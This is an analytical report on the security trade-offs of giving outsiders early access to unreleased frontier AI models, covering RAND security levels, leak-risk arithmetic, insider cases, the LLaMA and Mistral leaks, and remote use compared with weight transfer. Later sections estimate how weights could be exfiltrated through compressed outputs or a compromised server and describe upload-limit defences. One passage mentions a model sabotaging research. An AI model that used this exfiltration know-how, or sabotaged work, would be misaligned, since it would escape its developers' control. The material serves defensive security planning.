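# Wider Access to Unreleased Frontier AI Models and the Risk of Theft and Leaks

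## Who would get access to unreleased models, and what could be stolen

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them internally for months before release, and increasingly use them for coding and research during that time. An *unreleased model* is one that its developer uses or tests but has not made generally available. Many outside groups want earlier access, including government agencies, rival developers, auditors, safety researchers, and customers with urgent uses such as fixing software flaws. The usual objection is that each added party creates another opportunity for spying, theft or accidental leaks.

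The thing most worth stealing is the model's *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, puts the weights of leading models at terabytes of data and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and can run the model without its developer, needing only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND priced the computing power at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words, and an attacker might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

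A developer cannot recall, see, patch or switch off a stolen copy of its model, and the refusals and monitoring it added no longer constrain the person running that copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Its references point to a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Models can also be stolen before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 post from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that a company can end the risks of use by ending the use, whereas the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist and security is weak.

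Companies hold models back partly to test them, which is a good reason, and partly to stay ahead of competitors. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) asks why a company would give its rivals a tool that speeds up AI research when it could keep the tool for its own engineers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) expects the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them.

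In 2026, fear of misuse and the US government's involvement added to these reasons. In June, weeks after an executive order set up voluntary government vetting, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the Trump administration had approved. The same month, Anthropic restored its Mythos 5 model, but only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI called its restriction temporary. In September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). By November, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared that their companies' unreleased models were too unsafe to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).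 A few outside parties therefore already have early access, and the argument is over who else should have it.

### The case for wider access

One argument for wider access is that outsiders cannot check a model they cannot use. Testing a model shortly before public release is too late to prevent problems that arise while it is used in-house. METR lists three such dangers: theft, misuse by the developer's own staff, and a model that pursues goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging the research it is helping with. Without access, an auditor has to take the company's word on all three. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Even RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that security concerns should not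 impede safety-critical evaluation.

The rest of the case is that if a model makes its users much more productive, the developer's staff gain an advantage over everyone who might scrutinise them or prepare society for what they are building. *Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026), a post of 1 July, makes this argument most fully. It calls for near-equal access for outside safety researchers, auditors, forecasters, grantmakers and people working on cyber and biological defence. Nardo lists five causes of a gap in access, from most to least serious: developers never release the model; they release it late; they add safeguards that do not apply to their own staff; they charge too much or cap usage; or they keep the tools for further training to themselves.

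Nardo quantifies one of these causes, delay. A model's "uplift" is how much it speeds up its users' work. If uplift grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor every three months, people with a three-month-old model always stay behind by that factor. If growth is faster than exponential, the factor rises, and the same delay puts them further behind each year. The figures below are forecasts that Nardo took from the AI Futures model, a projection of AI progress. They show the uplift in software research and development for people with the newest internal model and for people with older ones.

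| Forecast date | Newest internal model | Model three months older | Model six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | perhaps 2× | perhaps 1.5× |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× |

On these numbers, a three-month delay leaves outsiders working at about 70 per cent of the developer's pace in mid-2028, 11 per cent in February 2029 and 5 per cent in May 2029. With a six-month delay, they would be working at less than 1 per cent of the developer's pace by that May. Nardo gives a more modest range in the post's summary, a relative advantage that grows from 2 to 60 times, and says the table probably overstates the gap because outsiders would mostly do work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software.

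The forecast's dramatic results all depend on the assumption that progress keeps accelerating. According to Nardo, release delays had done outsiders little harm before the spring of 2026, since a model a few weeks older was nearly as good. The forecast's direction seems sound, because any growth in uplift makes delays harmful to outsiders, and acceleration makes them more harmful. But the specific multiples are guesses about 2029.

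Researchers were quicker to object to Nardo's view that safeguards would matter little. In the replies, they reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic offered to the public, were blocking ordinary safety and strategy work. A METR employee wrote that working under those safeguards permanently would hamper METR's measurements of how well models do AI research. Another reply distinguished between using a model to get work done and studying the model itself. Studying a model requires deeper access, such as the ability to retrain it or look at its internals, and deeper access is harder to secure.

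The post also leaves out rival developers and governments, two of the recipients that security people worry about most. Nardo excludes rival developers because giving them access raises "thorny issues" and they have their own models, and governments because they have their own leverage over the companies. The post's calculations about delay apply to both groups as much as to anyone else, but Nardo does not argue that they should have access.

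### The objection, step by step

Security specialists use the term *attack surface* for all the people, accounts, machines and software through which an attacker could get in. With that term the objection to wider access runs as follows:

1. Every outside party with access enlarges the attack surface.
2. Each added person or system can fail. Someone takes a bribe, reuses a password, or leaves a server without its updates.
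3. Some failures are permanent, because nobody can call back what has leaked.
4. Each added party therefore raises the chance of a permanent loss, and withdrawing access afterwards does not repair it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how developers' technical know-how leaks, treats it as a general rule that risk rises with the number of employees or contractors who handle a secret. RAND has also catalogued 38 routes to a model's weights in nine categories, from unpatched software to extortion to armed break-in, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a bribed engineer can still steal the weights from an organisation with excellent network defences.

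The step from "some failures are permanent" to "each added party raises the chance of a permanent loss" depends on what the added party has that could be stolen. *Weight transfer* means giving an outside party its own copy of the weights. *Remote inference* means letting an outside party send inputs to a model and receive its outputs while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. A burglar at an auditor's office would find the weights under weight transfer, but under remote inference perhaps only a laptop with a password on it. The premises also don't specify how much risk each party adds, so they cover a party that raises it slightly as well as one that doubles it.

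### Four different losses

People use "stolen" to describe at least four kinds of events, which differ in what the attacker gains and whether the developer can undo the damage.

*Weight theft* means obtaining a copy of the weights without permission. It is the worst of the four in the short run, because the thief immediately has a working model and can retrain it, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. The theft can't be undone, but the copy loses value as better models appear, which makes unreleased models especially attractive targets. According to AI Frontiers, a country trying to reach the leading edge would have to steal the newest internal model, because stealing one that had already been released would leave it behind.

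*Unauthorised use* means running a model through someone else's access without obtaining its weights. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of the internal language models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. This is the kind of accident the objection predicts. The developer can end the intruder's access by cancelling the credential, but it can't undo what the intruder has already done, which could include using the model to find a way into a power grid. The harm therefore depends on how long the intrusion lasts and how closely somebody is watching.

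*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The attacker needs only a large number of the original model's answers, and may get them through a legitimate account. Closing the account stops further collection but does not affect the answers already gathered or any model already trained on them. The resulting model is an imitation and may fall well short of the original.

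People most often overlook the leakage of know-how about how a model was made: its training methods, design choices, and data preparation techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that someone might reveal an idea worth years of progress in a few sentences at a party, whereas weights run to terabytes and sit on guarded servers. The stakes are high because improvements in methods compound. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method can also improve every later model the thief trains, while stolen weights supply only one model.

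However, a training recipe is of little use to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to follow it, though the thief could sell it to someone better equipped. The advantage it gives also ends, sometimes within weeks, when others find the same idea or a better one. Until then, a leak is as irreversible as the theft of model weights, because a rival can't unlearn the recipe.

These differences matter when deciding who should get which kind of access. A selected customer who only sends prompts is a possible source of unauthorised use and distillation. Such a customer learns little about how the developer built the model, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outputs and response times can hint at its architecture. An auditor who reads internal documents, or a rival's engineer who discusses work with the developer's staff, can leak know-how without having access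 to the weights. Someone who steals the weights may also learn from them some of the methods used to build the model.

### Who the attackers are

Whether model weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a matching security level for weights for each class, from SL1 to SL5. Each level builds on the ones below it.

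| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough scale of one operation | Strength of the assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access | Likely stops them |
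| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Likely stops most |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Could plausibly claim to stop most |

An *insider* here is a person with legitimate access who steals, leaks, or is tricked or coerced into helping an attacker. RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because guarding against either costs about the same, even though the measures differ. SL2 does not cover insiders, which matters because the proposal would give more people legitimate access. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

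A security level (SL) describes the defences around a particular copy of the weights. RAND warns that an additional, less secure copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive system. If a developer protects its copy with SL4 defences but an agency protects another with only SL2 defences, any competent crime syndicate could steal the weights from the agency.

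## How much risk each additional person or organisation adds

Anyone with access to a secret has some chance of leaking it in a given year, whether by stealing it, by being careless or by falling for an attacker's trick. Call that chance pᵢ for person i, and assume for now that one person's leak has no bearing on anybody else's. The chance that nobody leaks is then everyone's chance of not leaking, (1 − pᵢ), multiplied together. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

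chance of at least one leak = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The sign ∏ means that the terms after it are multiplied together. For two people with yearly chances of 10 and 20 per cent, the result is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28 per cent.

The real chances are unknown but presumably far smaller. The table uses an invented annual chance of 0.0005 per person, or an average of one leak per person every 2,000 years. It compares adding 50 outsiders to a loose organisation, where 1,000 people have access, with adding 50 to a tight one, where 20 do.

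| Staff with access | No outsiders | 50 outsiders as reliable as staff | 50 outsiders ten times as likely to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.4% | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 22.9% |

If the outsiders are as reliable as staff, they barely change the loose organisation's risk but more than triple the tight one's. The increases are much closer in percentage points, at 1.5 for the loose organisation and 2.4 for the tight one. The 50 people have the same 2.5 per cent chance of causing a leak in either organisation, but in the loose one some of those leaks would come on top of one that would have happened anyway. Even after admitting them, the tight organisation has less than a tenth of the loose one's risk.

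A developer with 1,000 people on its access list therefore has a weak case for turning away 50 reliable outsiders because of headcount alone. If it admitted all 50 and removed access from 100 of its own staff, its risk would fall slightly, to 37.8 per cent.

When people's yearly chances of leaking are small, they roughly add up, so the proportional increase in risk is about the sum of the outsiders' chances divided by the sum of the staff's. In the tight organisation, adding 50 outsiders to 20 equally reliable staff raises the risk by about 250 per cent. If the outsiders are ten times as likely to leak, this method gives an increase of 2,500 per cent. That is a slight overestimate, because the chances are no longer so small; in the table, the risk rises about 23-fold. Outsiders who have access only for the three months before a release add about a quarter of the risk they would add over a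 full year, so 50 reliable ones would raise the tight organisation's risk from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent.

### Outsiders numbering a fifth of staff

A commenter replying to *Model access for third-parties* wrote that it seemed "totally doable" to admit outsiders without raising actual risk much, if there were about one for every five employees with access. The commenter was discussing interfaces that let outsiders retrain a model on the developer's machines, and conceded that these might still leak know-how and invite misuse.

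If the outsiders are as reliable as staff, the claim holds, because adding a fifth more people can't raise the risk by more than a fifth. Adding 200 outsiders raises the loose organisation's risk from 39.4 to 45.1 per cent, and adding four raises the tight one's from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. If the outsiders are ten times as likely to leak as staff, the risks rise to 77.7 and 3.0 per cent, increases that are hard to describe as "not much". The tight organisation's risk rises by less than half only if each outsider is less than about two and a half times as likely to leak as an employee.

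A fifth of the staff may also be very few people. The same commenter thought it plausible that companies would restrict their best models to an ever smaller group of employees, possibly in a secret silo. If the silo had 20 people, a fifth would be four, and the post lists more than 25 organisations that might deserve access. According to the post, three to five of them might account for most of the benefit, but four places would hardly be enough even for those.

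The commenter's better argument is that as models grow more capable, companies will want to rely less on trusting their employees and more on systems that stay safe even if an adversary has an employee's access. Such systems lower every pᵢ, and a developer that has built them for its own staff can offer them to outsiders with little extra work. In the formula, cutting everyone's chance of leaking by a factor of ten reduces the total risk about as much as cutting the number of people by a factor of ten.

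### Where the formula misleads

The most clearly wrong assumption is that each person's risk of causing a theft or leak is independent of everyone else's. Fifty auditors at one firm share an office network, a login system and a manager who decides whether to pay for security. One break-in could expose all of them at once.

If pᵢ already includes those shared causes, the formula overstates the chance of at least one leak, because the failures tend to happen together. In practice, anyone estimating pᵢ is likely to think about bribes and lost laptops and leave the shared causes out. Adding a separate chance of failure for each organisation fixes this. If that chance is 2 per cent a year, again an invented figure, and each person's stays at 0.0005, 50 people at a single organisation bring a 4.4 per cent chance of a leak, while the same 50 spread over ten organisations bring 20.3 per cent. On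 these assumptions, the first person at a new organisation adds about 40 times as much risk as the next colleague, so a developer would do better to give access to 50 people at one well-run auditor than to five people at each of ten.

The formula also treats leaks as random accidents, but spies choose their targets. If a spy service could make only one approach a year and knew exactly whom to pick, the yearly risk would be the chance that the weakest person on the list gives in, however long the list. If that chance is 2 per cent, adding 50 outsiders who are less likely to give in doesn't change the risk, while adding a single outsider with a 10 per cent chance raises it fivefold. Real attackers know less than this and can try more than once, so the actual risk lies somewhere between this case and the formula's, but the least secure recipient still matters far more than an average would suggest.

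Attackers can only target the organisations they know about. One participant in the July discussion suggested that an evaluator might want to keep special access quiet, since hackers and spies would go after its credentials. Others objected strongly, because an evaluator bound to secrecy could not complain publicly if a company denied it the access it needed. Secrecy would lower the evaluator's risk of attack, but it would also remove some of the accountability that justifies its access.

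Detection lowers the risk that each person adds. People who expect their employer to catch them are less likely to steal, and an alert security team can stop a slow theft before it is complete. At SL3, RAND says that staff with access should know the company monitors what they do with the weights, and that the company should watch continuously for anomalies. A developer can monitor outsiders as closely as staff only when they work on its machines.

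Finally, the risks of weight theft, unauthorised use, distillation and leaked know-how have to be calculated separately, not combined into a single number. Adding fifty remote users might triple one of these risks and barely change another.

### How many routes to the weights involve people

Much of the danger to weights doesn't depend on headcount. Of the 38 routes in RAND's catalogue, seven depend on people by definition. RAND classes five of these as human intelligence: bribes, extortion, planting a candidate among the organisation's recruits, leverage over the organisation as a whole, and access that the organisation itself has approved. The other two, which RAND files elsewhere, are social engineering (manipulating someone into giving up a credential or opening a door) and vendors who have access to information.

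That makes seven of 38 on a strict count. The true share is larger, because an insider can help with many of the others, for instance by plugging in a device or reporting which server is out of date. RAND notes that insider threats are part of many of its nine categories.

Some routes to theft or leaks increase with the number of organisations rather than the number of people, such as extra copies of the weights with weaker protection, or devices kept at other sites. Others would remain even if the developer gave no outsiders access. For example, an attacker could, without anyone's help, exploit a flaw in the developer's own software that the developer has not discovered.

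These last routes set a minimum level of risk, which changes the earlier result. Suppose that hackers with no inside help have a 10 per cent chance a year of getting the weights. The tight organisation's risk then starts at 10.9 per cent instead of 1.0, and adding 50 reliable outsiders raises it to 13.1 per cent. That is an increase of a fifth, whereas before the risk tripled. A developer that hasn't shut out ordinary hackers therefore gets much less protection from refusing outsiders than it may think.

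RAND calls reducing the number of people with authorised access to the weights a critical part of SL3, the first of its security levels to cover insiders. It reasons that a shorter list means fewer people who might be disloyal, and also fewer people for attackers to impersonate and fewer devices for them to take over. The advice doesn't apply to auditors who only send prompts, because they can't reach the weights.

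RAND pairs this advice with measures that reduce the risk each person poses. Authorised users should work through software that makes the weights hard to copy, which is feasible because most uses of a model don't require reading the weights in full. SL3 also includes multiparty authorisation, under which no one can carry out a sensitive action alone. If each person has a 0.0005 chance of being corrupt in a given year, the chance that a group of 70 contains the two corrupt people needed for a theft is about 0.06 per cent, far below the 1.0 per cent for 20 people who can each act alone. This calculation understates the risk if an attacker recruits both members of the pair or two friends share a grievance, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

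RAND gives no yearly rate for any of this. It based its feasibility scores on consultations with experts. It interviewed 32 people for the study, including two specialists in insider threats. They generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger, but disagreed widely about how feasible the human intelligence routes were.

### Two insider cases

Court records provide firmer but limited evidence. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment put the number above 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. While still employed at Google, he founded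 a company in China that proposed to train large models, and he downloaded the files to his own computer shortly before leaving.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, but he let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September, Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

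The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, the uploads went on for a year at one of the world's most technically capable companies, so a competent thief with the same access might have done much more damage. A sentence of under a year is also a modest deterrent to someone who wants to build a company.

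In the second case, on 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. Police arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and will stand trial in January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage.

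OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond in late November. Prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, according to a defence motion described in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming their investigation was over.

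If the allegations are true, the case shows that an access list may offer little protection. The criminal complaint describes an employee who worked in the building but had no authority to enter the room. An outside auditor who uses a model remotely would not have had the chance to enter it. Outsiders may face less vetting and supervision than employees, but they also don't have access to the building, meetings or internal documents, so they could well pose less risk of leaking know-how.

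Both cases involve employees, and neither involves model weights. They also can't be used to calculate a yearly rate of theft, because that would require knowing how many people had comparable access and how many thefts went unnoticed, and the second number is unknowable.

### The search for a measured rate

The closest thing to a measured rate comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) modelled how long a large group could keep a secret. He used 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the formula above for N equally reliable people, as the yearly rate at which a secret is exposed. He estimated p from three secrets that had come out, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each did.

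The first four columns below give his cases and results. The last three give the formula's results when his rates are applied to groups of 20, 70 and 1,000.

| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Yearly chance per person | 20 people | 70 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 | 0.008% | 0.03% | 0.4% |
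| Tuskegee study, which withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 | 0.008% | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| FBI's unsound forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 21.7% |

The invented rate of 0.0005 is about twice Grimes's highest rate and more than 100 times his lowest. He concluded that conspiracies that last probably do so because they stay small, not because their members are unusually discreet. At his lowest rate, at most 1,257 people can share a secret if the chance of exposure over ten years is to stay below 5 per cent. His findings support RAND's advice about headcount with a quite different kind of evidence.

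The rates transfer poorly to AI models, partly for statistical reasons that Grimes himself gives. He studied only secrets that came out, which raises the estimates, and he counted whole workforces, including thousands of people who knew nothing, which lowers them. For Tuskegee, he used a modern staffing figure for the entire US Public Health Service. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) extended the model to groups that grow over time but reused the lowest of the three rates, so it supplies no new measurement.

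The leaks Grimes studied also differ from the theft of model weights. All three secrets came out because somebody thought the public ought to know about wrongdoing, whereas a person who sells weights to a foreign state has other motives and wants nobody to find out. Edward Snowden, who exposed the surveillance, was a contractor, not a member of the government agency's own staff. Grimes could date the leaks because they made the news, but most of the state operations known to the national security experts RAND consulted never became public. He also left out break-ins by outsiders. Finally, a whistleblower needs to take only a story or some documents, not terabytes of data.

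The comparison between group sizes does carry over. The chance of a leak for a small group is about 60 times higher in the third row of the table than in the first, but in every row, going from 20 people to 70 multiplies the chance by about three and a half. A developer that has given few people access can therefore estimate, without knowing the underlying rate, how much a proposed group of outsiders would multiply the risk from people, provided it can judge how the outsiders compare with its own staff.

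## Handing over a copy of the weights compared with remote use

The risk an outsider poses compared with an employee depends mainly on whether the outsider holds a copy of the weights or only has remote access. For ordinary work, either arrangement serves an agency about equally well, but the two have different points of failure.

### Where a transferred copy can escape

A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. If a developer gave an agency a copy, it would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

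Someone at the developer has to copy the weights, which means making an exception to the many defences that exist to prevent copying. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, a May 2025 account of the tier of safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, lists a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. This rule makes a rogue export harder, but it doesn't stop two honest people from leaving a spare copy in a temporary folder or forgetting to close the route they opened for the transfer.

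The copy then travels over a network or on a drive that somebody carries. Encryption makes an intercepted copy useless as long as the key travels separately. If the key travels with the copy, a thief needs little time, because 1,000 GB takes just over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

Once an agency receives a copy of the weights, the copy's safety depends on the agency's administrators, network and backup system. Backup software may duplicate the file automatically, so even the agency may not know how many copies it has.

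To run the model, the agency has to decrypt the weights and load them into its computers' memory. Anyone who controls those computers may then be able to read the weights. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that protecting a machine's memory from someone with unlimited physical access is extremely difficult. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety commitments.) Secure enclaves, which isolate data in hardware that even the machine's operator can't read, could reduce this risk.

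Finally, the agency can wipe its drives and sign a statement that it has deleted its copy, but the developer has no way to check that no backup survives. RUSI includes "access persistence" in its list of seven security risks from outside evaluation, and recommends time-limited access. A developer can enforce a time limit on remote use by making the password expire, but it has to rely on the agency's word that a copy of the weights has been deleted.

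An attacker needs only one copy of the weights and can target whichever is easiest to steal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of theft is 1 per cent at the developer and 10 per cent at the agency. The chance that the weights are stolen from at least one of them is then 10.9 per cent. If the developer spends heavily to cut its own chance to 0.1 per cent, the total falls only to 10.1 per cent, whereas halving the agency's chance would cut it to about 6 per cent. In practice, the overall risk depends mostly on the worst-protected site, and spending on security anywhere else does little to reduce it.

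The same calculation can favour a transfer. If the agency keeps its copy in a guarded facility where the chance of theft is 0.1 per cent, the total chance of theft rises only from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. A developer considering a transfer should therefore look at the building and network where the copy will sit, and at how many further copies the recipient will make, rather than rely on the recipient's general reputation for secrecy.

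### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the full weights to researchers it approved case by case. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that somebody soon posted a torrent, a file for downloading over a peer-to-peer network, on the message board 4chan. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. It also appeared to be filing takedown requests, and at least one online copy disappeared. By then, 4chan users said they were running the model on their own machines.

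That June, the leaders of the US Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent within days of the announcement. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered remote access or a restricted environment on its own systems instead. They also conceded that some research and testing is harder on closed systems such as GPT-4, which is the case for handing over weights.

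One researcher compared the leaked files with the copy Meta had distributed and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. If Meta sent everyone the same files, investigators could not tell from the files whose copy had leaked.

The Mistral leak involved far fewer recipients. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it scored close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

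Mensch played down the leak, calling the model old and saying that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". He left a comment suggesting that the poster consider crediting Mistral, rather than demanding the model's removal. A company whose best unreleased model had leaked would be unlikely to respond so calmly.

The customer's copy was quantised, meaning that Mistral had stored its numbers at lower precision, but it still had value. It also carried a watermark, which could help establish where the copy came from, although Mensch did not say whether Mistral traced it that way. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested watermarks hidden in model weights and found that they took few resources to add and were reasonably hard to remove. A developer that must hand over copies should mark each one differently, since recipients who know that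 a leak will be traced to them have a reason to be careful.

Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's model both leaked from copies that the companies had given to outsiders, which is strong evidence that transferring weights is risky. Meta gave full copies to a broad research community after light vetting, so its leak is weak evidence about the risk of giving a copy to a single agency with a guarded facility. The Mistral leak is a closer precedent for early access, because it took only one employee at one selected customer. However, neither leak shows that transfers are the main way weights are leaked or stolen, because a spy who copied a model from a developer's server would want to keep it secret, unlike someone who posts one on 4chan.

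### A remote session, step by step

With remote inference, the weights never make that journey. For an auditor, a session goes like this:

1. The auditor logs in. The developer checks that the account is still valid and which models it may use.
2. The auditor sends a request, usually text, and the developer can screen it before passing it to the model.
3. The developer's machines run the model on the request. The auditor has no login for those machines.
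4. Filters check the answer. Those that Anthropic described in 2025 check both requests and answers in real time, and block a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
5. The answer goes back to the auditor, and the developer deducts its length from the account's allowance.
6. The developer records who sent the request, when, and what came back.

Remote use gives the developer controls that it would lose by handing over a copy of the weights. It can cancel a login within minutes of a theft or on the day a contract ends. It can restrict an account to one model, to a few requests an hour, or to office hours at the auditor's address. If it finds a flaw in its filters, it can fix the flaw once for all users. It can also relax the filters for a single auditor who needs to test the model without them, then restore them afterwards.

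With remote use, the developer's log makes misuse traceable, at least to an account. If someone steals an auditor's password and uses the model to plan a cyberattack, the developer can see which requests came through that login and what the intruder learned. If the developer hands over a copy of the weights, any log belongs to the recipient, and a thief who takes the weights elsewhere can use them without leaving a log.

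Remote access also has drawbacks for the auditor. The developer can watch the tests as they happen, and a dishonest one could recognise the auditor's account and serve it a better-behaved model. Usage logs may hold unpublished findings or a customer's secrets, which makes them worth stealing. Running software and storage for thousands of accounts also leaves more room for mistakes than guarding one file. Most of these problems have remedies that don't require handing over the weights, such as keeping logs for a shorter time or letting the auditor use accounts that the developer's model team can't identify.

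### How much of a model one account could carry away

The large size of the weights helps the developer. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Each choice conveys about 17 bits of information, because 2¹⁷ is roughly 130,000. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact figure for one common vocabulary as 16.61 bits, which is an upper bound.

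Suppose an auditor has an allowance of one billion tokens, which is generous for most projects. At 17 bits per token, that is 17 billion bits, or about 2 GB, while the trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 GB. Even if every bit of every answer were part of the weights, the auditor would receive 0.2 per cent of them. Getting them all would take 471 such allowances, or 39 years at one allowance a month.

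The 0.2 per cent is too low if the thief can shrink the weights before sending them. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and, after a modest amount of further training, it lost only 1.6 per cent in accuracy on a standard test of knowledge. They suggest that much larger models might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, but for this estimate they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. The table applies their figures to a trillion parameters.

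| Bits per parameter | Size of the whole model | Share that fits in one billion tokens | Allowances needed for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one byte) | 1,000 GB | 0.2% | 471 |
| 1.15 (shown on a small model) | 144 GB | 1.5% | 68 |
| 0.1 (speculative) | 12.5 GB | 17% | 6 |

In the last row, the limit on a single account no longer offers much protection. But output can carry 17 bits per token only if it looks like gibberish. Ordinary prose carries much less because it is predictable. Rinberg and Carrell's team compressed chatbot answers to about 9 per cent of the upper bound, and at that rate a billion tokens of normal-looking text would carry about 0.2 GB.

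More importantly, the table describes a server that is trying to send out the weights. A server working as intended sends answers to questions, and an auditor can't obtain the weights simply by asking. As a partial exception, Brown and colleagues cite 2024 work in which researchers recovered the exact final layer of a model through its public interface. A patient user can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation without learning any of its weights, and a limit based on the size of the weights can't be relied on to prevent that.

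### When an attacker controls the server

A token allowance works because the server counts tokens and stops at the limit. An attacker who has taken over the server can switch off the counter, or send the weights out through thousands of accounts that each stay within their limits. How much the attacker can steal then depends on how much data the whole service sends out.

A popular model that produced, hypothetically, a trillion tokens a day would send out up to 2,125 GB daily, more than twice the size of its weights. Any cap on total output low enough to stop someone from smuggling out the weights would also disrupt customers' normal work, unless the developer found a way to send much less data per answer.

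Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposed a way to compress a strong model's answers before they leave the protected data centre. The developer places a weaker model, which it can accept losing, both inside and outside the data centre. It then sends out the strong model's answers as corrections to the weaker model's predictions. Redwood estimated about a 25 per cent chance that this could cheaply rule out theft over the network.

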